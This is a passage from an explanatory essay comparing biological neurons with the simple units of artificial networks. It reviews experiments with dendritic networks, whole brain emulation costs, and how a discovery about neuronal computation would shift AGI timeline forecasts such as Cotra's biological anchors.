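Simple units can therefore imitate any computable process inside a neuron, given enough of them, but training may not find the right weights. A network that computes parity is easy to build by hand, yet the usual training methods struggle to find one as the number of inputs grows, because a small change to one weight reveals almost nothing about the solution. Complex units could still be valuable if they made good solutions easier to learn or reduced the computation needed.

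*Avoiding Catastrophe* (2022), for example, compared a network with dendrite-like units to a conventional network that had 500,000 more adjustable parameters. Both learned several tasks by trial and error. The dendritic network did far better, and the conventional network did not catch up even when given still more parameters. The paper concludes that the two kinds of network are not equivalent. But it attributes the conventional network's failure to interference between the training signals from different tasks, which is a problem with learning. Some network of simple units could still compute whatever the dendritic one had learned.

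### Where a language model looks up a fact

Gallistel argues that a brain must be able to store a fact, find it later and use it in a calculation that nobody foresaw. Language models can do this through attention.

As a transformer processes a text, it turns each word or part of a word into a key and a value, which are both lists of numbers. The key works like a label, and the value holds the information to retrieve. When the model needs something from earlier in the text, it produces a query and compares it with every key:

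matchᵢ = query · keyᵢ

shareᵢ = e^(matchᵢ) / (e^(match₁) + … + e^(matchₙ))

result = share₁ × value₁ + … + shareₙ × valueₙ

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. (Models also scale the matches, which I have left out.)

Suppose a text describes an eastern feeding site 30 metres away and a northern one 40 metres away. Let the eastern key be (1, 0) and the northern key (0, 1), with values of 30 and 40. A query of (0, 5) scores 0 against the eastern key and 5 against the northern key. The northern site's share is therefore 99.3%, and the result is 39.9. A larger query would bring the result closer to 40. In a real model each value is a long list of numbers, but the lookup works the same way.

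If someone then asks how much farther the northern site is, the model can retrieve both distances and subtract, even if the text never mentions the difference and the model had not computed it in advance. It also stored the distances after reading them once, without changing any weights.

The store grows as the text gets longer, which gives it the same advantage that Akhlaghpour claims RNA strands have over networks of fixed size. But it has a maximum length and normally lasts only as long as the conversation or task. An AI agent can keep a fact for longer by saving it in a file and reading the file later.

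Facts learned in training are in the weights instead. A transformer's feed-forward layers also work by matching and retrieving:

result = f(key₁ · x) × value₁ + f(key₂ · x) × value₂ + …

Here x is the current signal, each unit's incoming weights are its key, and its outgoing weights are its value. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues edited the weights of one layer in a language model so that its output placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Gershman's test requires this kind of specific false memory, although this one was created in an artificial network.

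But facts stored in a model's weights can behave more like Gallistel's bare associations. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often could not name A when asked what B was. The models could answer if the sentence was in the prompt. Newer models may do better, but the finding suggests that attention provides more flexible memory than weights alone.

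Gallistel could also reply that these networks run on ordinary computers, which keep every key, value and weight at a numbered address. This is the kind of memory that Gallistel thinks brains need. The success of AI therefore does not refute Gallistel's claim about brains, and the fact that engineers gave networks a store separate from their weights may even support it. But AI does show that an intelligent system can have such a store without keeping it in molecules or anywhere else inside its units.

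A brain might do something similar using a simplified form called linear attention, which combines all the keys and values in one table of weights. In the example, the weights would be 30 for the first entry of the query and 40 for the second, so a query of (0, 1) would retrieve 40. Rapidly changing synapses could serve as this table. However, facts with similar keys interfere with one another because they share weights.

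*The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) describes a brain-inspired language model that uses linear attention and ties its store to individual neurons. A version with 25 million parameters has 32,768 neurons, each with 256 numbers in the store. A brain could hold those numbers in synapses or in molecules inside the cell. The arithmetic would be the same either way, so a working model of this kind cannot show which the brain uses.

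### Do dendrites improve artificial networks?

Researchers can test whether complex units help by building networks with them. In *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning*, Chavlis and Poirazi (2024) gave each artificial neuron several dendrites. In the most efficient version, each dendrite received 16 inputs from one small patch of an image and sent its output to a single cell body. The table shows each network type's best accuracy on five image datasets.

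| Images | Conventional network | Dendrites with local inputs | Dendrites connected to the whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.0% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Clothing | 89.3% | 90.3% | 90.2% |
| Japanese characters | 91.6% | 91.9% | 90.6% |
| Letters and digits | 83.4% | 83.2% | 84.1% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 49.1% | 57.0% | 60.1% |

The gains were small except on the photographs, but networks whose dendrites had restricted inputs matched the conventional network's best accuracy with between a tenth and a thousandth as many trainable parameters. A conventional unit that receives a 28-by-28-pixel image has 784 weights and a constant, about 46 times as many parameters as a dendrite with 16 inputs, which has 16 weights and a constant. Dendritic networks were also less prone to overfitting, or learning accidental details of the training images that do not apply to new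 ones.

Each dendrite in these networks is itself a point neuron, and Chavlis and Poirazi acknowledge that the design can be viewed as a sparse conventional network, one with most of its connections missing. Its advantage over randomly connected sparse networks shrank but did not disappear when both received the same inputs. So the benefit came from choosing a good arrangement of simple units. This arrangement did not make training more efficient in every way, because the software needed an extra step to keep the missing connections out of the network.

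An accuracy of 60% on CIFAR-10 is also low, since conventional networks designed for images had passed 90% by the mid-2010s. *Memory-DD* (2025) notes that researchers had still not adequately compared dendritic models with mainstream networks on large datasets such as ImageNet.

In November 2026, Safaai, Richards and colleagues carried out one such test in *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology*. They replaced two of the large layers in AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, with 4,096 dendritic neurons and 820 inhibitory ones. The replacement kept about 1.4 million parameters after training, compared with roughly 54.5 million in the original layers. It was 1.3 percentage points more accurate than a sparse conventional replacement of about the same size.

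However, every replacement was less accurate than the original AlexNet, partly because retraining itself reduced accuracy. The researchers also removed most of the connections from the original layers and retrained those layers. The result was about as accurate as the dendritic version with a similar number of connections. The dendritic network also needed many more parameters during training, because its connections were selected from a larger set of candidates.

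The team's smaller experiments suggest that dendrites help most when neurons and connections are scarce. Spreading a limited number of connections across branches improved small networks, but helped less as the number of neurons grew. Adding levels of branching gave no benefit on clear images when the total number of branches and connections stayed the same. A neuron can therefore respond in very complex ways, as Aizenbud and colleagues found for human neurons, without being better at learning a task.

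Safaai and colleagues also tested a biological form of inhibition called shunting, which divides a signal instead of subtracting from it. For a branch at the end of a dendrite, with excitation E and inhibition I, the two rules are:

shunting: E / (1 + E + I)

subtraction: E − I

If E is 3 and I is 2, shunting gives 0.5 and subtraction gives 1. Doubling both inputs, as a brighter image might, raises the shunting result only to 0.55 but doubles the subtraction result. Even so, the trained networks coped better with large random changes in brightness when they used subtraction. Shunting helped deeply branched neurons cope with random noise. These differences largely disappeared in the AlexNet test.

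*Dendritic In-Context Learning in a Single-Layer Spiking Neural Network* (2026) reports the recent result most favourable to dendritic processing. The networks it tested had to infer a numerical rule from examples and apply it to a new case without changing their weights. With 25 input variables, a transformer scored 0.991, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. With 40 or more, the transformer scored almost zero in all six training runs, even with five times as much training. The dendritic network scored above 0.5 with 50 variables.

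The paper attributes the failures to the transformer's architecture. But with 30 variables, two of the six runs scored about 0.98 and three scored almost zero. The same architecture could represent the solution but did not reliably learn it, so training was at least part of the problem at that size. None of these experiments tested dendrites in a large, modern language model.

### Are simple units to blame for AI's weaknesses?

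Williams suggests that the intelligence needed to settle the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Models might solve the hardest problems in those fields and still struggle to plan a wedding. But this weakness would be evidence against simple units only if it were linked to their simplicity.

AI systems need far more data than people do. A child hears roughly 100 million words by the early teens, while large language models train on trillions. Overmann (2026), in *Creating Intelligence*, argues that general intelligence is better measured by how quickly a system learns new skills than by what it already knows, and that brains can learn from single experiences. Dendritic structure might help AI systems learn from less data, since Chavlis and Poirazi's networks resisted overfitting, but this was shown only on small image collections.

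More complex units do not necessarily learn more efficiently. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared transformers, which keep memory in a shared store, with LSTMs, an older design in which each unit has its own memory and gates that control what it keeps. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy at predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The comparison did not measure how much data each design needed, and an LSTM's memory is very different from a neuron's.

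Lasting learning after training has a clearer connection to dendrites. A language model can use a new fact while that fact is in the current text, but its weights usually don't change to store it. Retraining on new material can overwrite old knowledge because many facts and skills share the same weights. Chavlis and Poirazi tested for this overwriting by showing networks one category of clothing at a time. The conventional network reached 28% accuracy, while the one with local dendrites reached 60%. *Avoiding Catastrophe* found a similar advantage in learning several tasks.

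Separate branches may help because learning one thing changes fewer of the weights needed for another. But networks can also retain earlier learning without dendrites. One method stores a second number for each weight, which measures how much earlier tasks depend on it, and makes important weights harder to change. Another mixes old examples with the new ones. Overmann also says that current AI lacks continuous learning, but attributes this to the design of the networks. In Overmann's view, thinking emerges from large groups of neurons, "not the molecular behavior of a single cell".

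Brains also use much less energy than today's AI systems. A brain running on 20 watts uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours in 30 years. Overmann notes that clusters running language models need megawatts. At one megawatt, a cluster would use that much energy in just over five hours. The comparison is not entirely fair, because one trained model can serve millions of people, and evolution had already done some of the brain's training.

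Dendrites could reduce energy use if engineers built them into chips. *Dendritic Computing with Multi-Gate Ferroelectric Field-Effect Transistors* (Islam, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes a transistor with several inputs that imitates a branching neuron. In simulations, networks of these neurons outperformed networks without dendrites that had about 17 times as many trainable weights. But Overmann's proposal for cutting energy use has even simpler parts than today's AI. Its neurons are either on or off, with almost all of them off at any moment, and its connections are either present or absent.

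Artificial networks also make more mistakes when images are unclear. Dendrites made little difference to this weakness in the AlexNet test by Safaai and colleagues. Every network lost accuracy when the researchers added random noise to the images. The dendritic networks kept slightly more of their accuracy than the conventional replacements, and about as much as the unmodified AlexNet. When brightness varied widely, they kept slightly less than both.

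## Would such a discovery delay AGI?

If researchers established that neurons do a great deal of computing internally and keep much of what they learn in molecules, AGI would be no harder to build, because the discovery would change what people know about brains and not how brains work. Some people might conclude that AGI is further away than they had thought, while others might get a new idea for building it. The effect would depend on whether developers scale up current AI, design AI from the brain's algorithms or copy a whole brain.

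### Scaling up current AI

The discovery would have little direct effect on companies that scale up current AI, because their method does not depend on how neurons work. They train a network, test what it can do, and change the design or add computing power if the results disappoint.

*Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026 by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. Its peak speed is about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, which is higher than even Dettmers's estimate for the brain.

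The discovery could delay AGI indirectly if investors took it as proof that artificial neurons are too simple and funded fewer data centres. But investors can see what current AI models do, which is much better evidence of what simple units can achieve.

### Designing AI from the brain's algorithms

*Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021) assumes that human intelligence comes mainly from an undiscovered learning algorithm that is very unlike deep learning but that people could understand. The post argues that once researchers understood this algorithm, there would be at least a one-in-four chance of training human-level AI on an industrial scale within ten years, for less than $10 million per training run.

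Developing fast software and hardware would take perhaps three to six of the ten years. Deep learning took about seven years to go from AlexNet in 2012 to the language model GPT-2 in 2019, but a new algorithm could reuse many of the same tools and skills. Training might take up to five more years.

On this route, the discovery could slow researchers down if it showed that part of the algorithm is hidden inside neurons, where they have barely looked. Recordings of spikes and maps of synapses would then be incomplete, and researchers would have to learn to read molecules in working cells. Or the discovery could help them by revealing the algorithm, for instance by showing how a cell records something after one experience without disturbing older memories.

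Complicated chemistry doesn't necessarily mean a complicated program. The post gives the example of a ring of about 30 neurons that produces a steady rhythm. A programmer could replace the whole ring with one line:

y = sin(ωt + φ)

Here t is time, ω sets the speed of the rhythm and φ sets its starting point. If chemical reactions inside a single cell produced the rhythm instead, the same line would replace them. A program could also imitate a Purkinje cell's learned pause by storing a duration, such as 300 milliseconds.

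This shortcut fails if the process has no short description. If thousands of reactions affected what a neuron learned, and their effects differed between cell types, engineers might have to copy the biology in detail. They would then face many of the problems of emulating a whole brain.

### How much detail would a copied brain need?

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes a plan for copying a brain. Technicians would slice and scan a preserved brain, and software would turn the scans into a working model. Nobody would need to understand how the brain produces intelligence, as long as the model contained the right parts and the rules for how each part changes from moment to moment.

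Brain emulation is especially vulnerable to unexpected discoveries about what happens inside neurons, because someone copying a brain without understanding it has to know which details to include. An engineer who understands an algorithm can leave out whatever it does not need.

Whole brain emulation relies on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, where a model can summarize everything below a certain level of detail instead of simulating it. Computers have this property, because a simulation can reproduce a program by tracking its 0s and 1s without modeling the electric currents in the chip. Turbulent fluids lack it because small movements affect large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation would be infeasible if the brain had no suitable level at which to stop.

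They list 11 levels of detail. The table shows six, with the year they expected a supercomputer fast enough for each to cost $1 million.

| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Storage (terabytes) | Earliest year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking network | Spikes and the changing state of each synapse | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2019 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Also voltages, currents and ion channels in small compartments of each cell | 10²² | 10,000 | 2033 |
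| 6. Metabolome | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ | 2044 |
| 7. Proteome | Also concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes | 10²⁶ | 10⁷ | 2048 |
| 8. Protein complexes | Also the states of groups of joined proteins | 10²⁷ | 10⁸ | 2052 |
| 10. Single molecules | The position and movement of every molecule | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 2111 |

In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop, most experts thought emulation would require level 4, 5 or 6. Two thought it might need elements of levels 8 and 9, at least at first.

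Level 4 might be enough if neurons are simple and synaptic weights hold all memories. Computation in the dendrites would require level 5, and memories in proteins or gene activity would require level 7 or 8. Gallistel's RNA code does not fit neatly into any level, because a concentration gives the number of RNA molecules but not the order of their nucleotides.

Going from level 4 to level 7 multiplies the computing power by 100 million and moves the date from 2019 to 2048. But this probably exaggerates the cost of including molecular memory, because the estimate for level 7 updates every concentration 10,000 times a second. If slow molecules needed only one update a second, the calculation would be:

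10¹⁹ concentrations × 1,000 operations × 1 update per second = 10²² FLOP/s

That equals the total for level 5, so adding slow molecules to an electrical model would only double the computing resources it needs. Finding out which molecules are in a particular brain would be much harder than simulating them.

### What today's brain scans leave out

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) explains that electron microscopes show the shapes of neurons and their connections but very little about their molecules. Most connectomes therefore lack details such as which receptors each synapse has, and would miss any memories stored in molecules.

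Expansion microscopy may help. Researchers attach labels to chosen proteins and swell the tissue until individual synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope. The method can now distinguish about 20 proteins in the same tissue, but level 7 allows for about 1,000 kinds of protein and other molecules in each compartment. Scanning RNA sequences or the marks on DNA would need other techniques.

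Even without recording molecules, scanning a whole human brain is far beyond current projects. The largest human sample scanned in enough detail to show synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain. It contains about 16,000 cells, and people had fully checked only 104 of those in the original release. Scanning a whole brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes.

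The cost of mapping neurons and their connections has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome to about $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and large mammalian neurons are harder to trace.

However, an emulation could count as AGI without having any particular person's memories. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish between an emulation that behaves and learns like a typical human and one that reproduces an individual. If a scan missed the molecules that stored someone's memories, the emulation might be like a person with severe amnesia who could still learn. It would need to simulate the molecular process that forms new memories, but not the molecules that stored the old ones.

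Researchers could look for that process in small animals first. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend recording activity, wiring and molecules together in individual worms, fish and flies, then testing which details a model needs.

Delaying emulation would delay AGI only if emulation would otherwise come first, which looks unlikely. In the survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, neuroscientists' median estimate for the first human emulation was 2125. Sandberg and Bostrom also pointed out that powerful AI could speed up neuroscience and help make emulation possible.

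### Forecasts anchored to the brain

The discovery would more directly affect forecasts that use the brain to estimate how much computing AGI needs. The best known is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report. Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

The method treats the human brain as proof that some amount of computing is enough to produce general intelligence. Epoch AI explained in a 2022 guide to the report that this computing can be counted in several ways, each of which gives an "anchor". The table shows the median for each anchor in FLOP, the total number of operations in training, and the weight Cotra gave it.

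| Anchor | What it is based on | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computing a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a network with the brain's computing power, when up to 17 minutes of experience shows whether a change helped | 10³² | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with 17 minutes to 12 days of experience | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
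| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with 12 days to 32 years of experience | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computing by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The last 10% covered the possibility that all the anchors were much too low.

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to follow. It starts from Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power and a childhood of about 30 years, or a billion seconds:

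10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, partly because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. She also gave less weight to very small amounts of computing, since companies could already afford those and had not produced transformative AI. This brought the median to about 10²⁸.

Cotra then estimated when a developer could afford each amount, given cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets. The combined forecast had a median date of 2052 for transformative AI, with an 8% chance of it arriving before 2030.

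### What went wrong with the forecast

According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a median in the 2050s no longer looked plausible by February 2026. The review attributes the error mainly to underestimated growth in "effective compute", the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Cotra's figures implied that it would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Most of the gap came from algorithms, which became about three times as efficient each year instead of 1.3 times.

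Cotra based the lower figure mainly on one study of image recognition, and said she had spent the least time on this part of the model. The study measured progress on a task where researchers had already found most of the easy improvements. Progress on the hardest AI tasks was much faster.

Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model accounted for AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's measured growth rates into Davidson's model and got 2030.

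The review concludes that the anchors themselves held up well, which is hard to confirm because nobody will know how much computing AGI takes until someone builds it. It also notes that 2030 matches current opinion, but agreement with other forecasts doesn't test the model. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had objected that the anchors were untrustworthy and that a new method might make the calculation irrelevant.

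Although the forecast averaged several anchors, it still depended heavily on the estimate of the brain's FLOP/s, which a discovery about neurons could change. According to the review, using only the anchor based on the human brain and tasks lasting hours to days would give nearly the same forecast.

### How long would a 10,000-fold increase take?

Suppose the discovery raised the estimate of the brain's computing power from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and the computing needed to train AGI rose by the same factor of 10,000. The delay would be:

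delay = log(increase in computing needed) / log(yearly growth in computing)

With training compute growing fivefold a year, this gives 4 / 0.70, or about 5.7 years. The estimate depends on the assumed growth rate.

| What grows | Growth per year | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute, including better algorithms | 10.7-fold | 3.9 years |
| Computing used to train leading language models | 5-fold | 5.7 years |
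| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | 10 years |
| Chip performance per dollar, on a fixed budget | 1.49-fold | 23 years |

Fivefold growth may not last long enough. Training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, and at that rate a $1 billion training run would cost $1.3 trillion after 5.7 years. That is more than the whole industry's annual capital spending, which Epoch AI puts at close to $1 trillion. Epoch AI also notes that the top developers' computing has been growing faster than the world's total, and that this growth could slow once they use a much larger share of that total.

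Longer training runs have provided about a third of the growth since 2018. But runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and Epoch AI expects leading models to reach that limit around 2027. If developers can't make up the difference with more chips, the delay would be closer to ten years than to six.

Training could also take more than 10,000 times as much computing. In Cotra's neural network anchors, a network that does more computing per second also has more parameters, and more parameters require more training data. If the data increased in proportion, training would take 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million, times as much computing. At fivefold annual growth, the delay would be 11.4 years.

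All these figures assume that AGI needs as much computing power as the brain and that computing power is all developers lack. If AGI can work with much less than a brain uses, a higher estimate for the brain would cause no delay. If developers also lack the right algorithm, the delay depends on how long they take to find one, and we can infer little about that from the growth of computing power.

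### What current forecasts rest on

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that AGI forecasts in early 2026 ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. The later dates came mainly from people who expected current methods to fail. Crox's forecast of 2030 still relies on an estimate of how much computing AGI needs. If that estimate rose 10,000-fold and effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year, the forecast would move to about 2034.

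Other forecasts extrapolate from what AI systems can do. The evaluation group METR measures the length of tasks that AI can complete, based on how long they would take a person. In February 2026 the figure was approaching one day. The AI Futures team, a forecasting group, guessed that AI would start seriously improving itself when it could handle tasks lasting between a few weeks and a few months.

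The underlying trends had not stalled by November 2026. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models trained to reason at length appeared. Models without this training had improved by 6 points a year.

Such trends can break, but learning something new about neurons would not break them. The discovery would matter more to people who already expect current methods to fail, because it might explain what those methods lack.

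### When the discovery would point to a longer wait

AGI could be much further away if current methods stall because they lack something that happens inside neurons. Suppose AI stopped improving, even with more computing power, because it could not learn lasting skills from a few experiences. If people can do this because of molecular processes that nobody yet understands, developers might have to wait for neuroscientists to explain those processes before they could build AGI.

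That wait could last decades. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers still struggle to track the chemical signals between neurons on a large scale, and following changes inside each cell would probably be harder. But the discovery would reveal an existing obstacle rather than cause the delay, and finding that obstacle sooner would help researchers overcome it.

A general slowdown in AI progress would be only weak evidence that AI lacks a process found inside neurons, since developers might simply have run out of money or training data. It would be better evidence if networks of many designs, including larger ones, kept failing at an ability that animals lose when scientists block a particular process inside their neurons. The case would be stronger still if adding an artificial version of that process fixed the problem, and using the same amount of computing on a conventional network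 did not.

### When it would point to faster progress

The same discovery could instead show engineers a more efficient way to learn. A person reaches adulthood after about 10²⁴ operations, using Carlsmith's central estimate. If neurons do 10,000 times as much computing as that, the total is 10²⁸. Colossus 2 could perform that many operations in:

10²⁸ / (1.5 × 10²¹) ≈ 6.7 million seconds, or 77 days

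Real programs run below the hardware's peak speed, so training might take many months. But even if neurons are far more complex than most researchers think, the hardware to train a program that learns as efficiently as a person may already exist.

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor little weight partly because companies could already have afforded the computing it calls for. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* replies that they could not have used an algorithm that nobody had discovered. Finding an important learning process inside neurons would make that reply more convincing.

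To show that the process was useful for AI, researchers would need to build it into a network that learned from far less data than a conventional one using the same amount of computation, and the advantage would have to persist in large networks. Dendritic designs have not yet passed that test.
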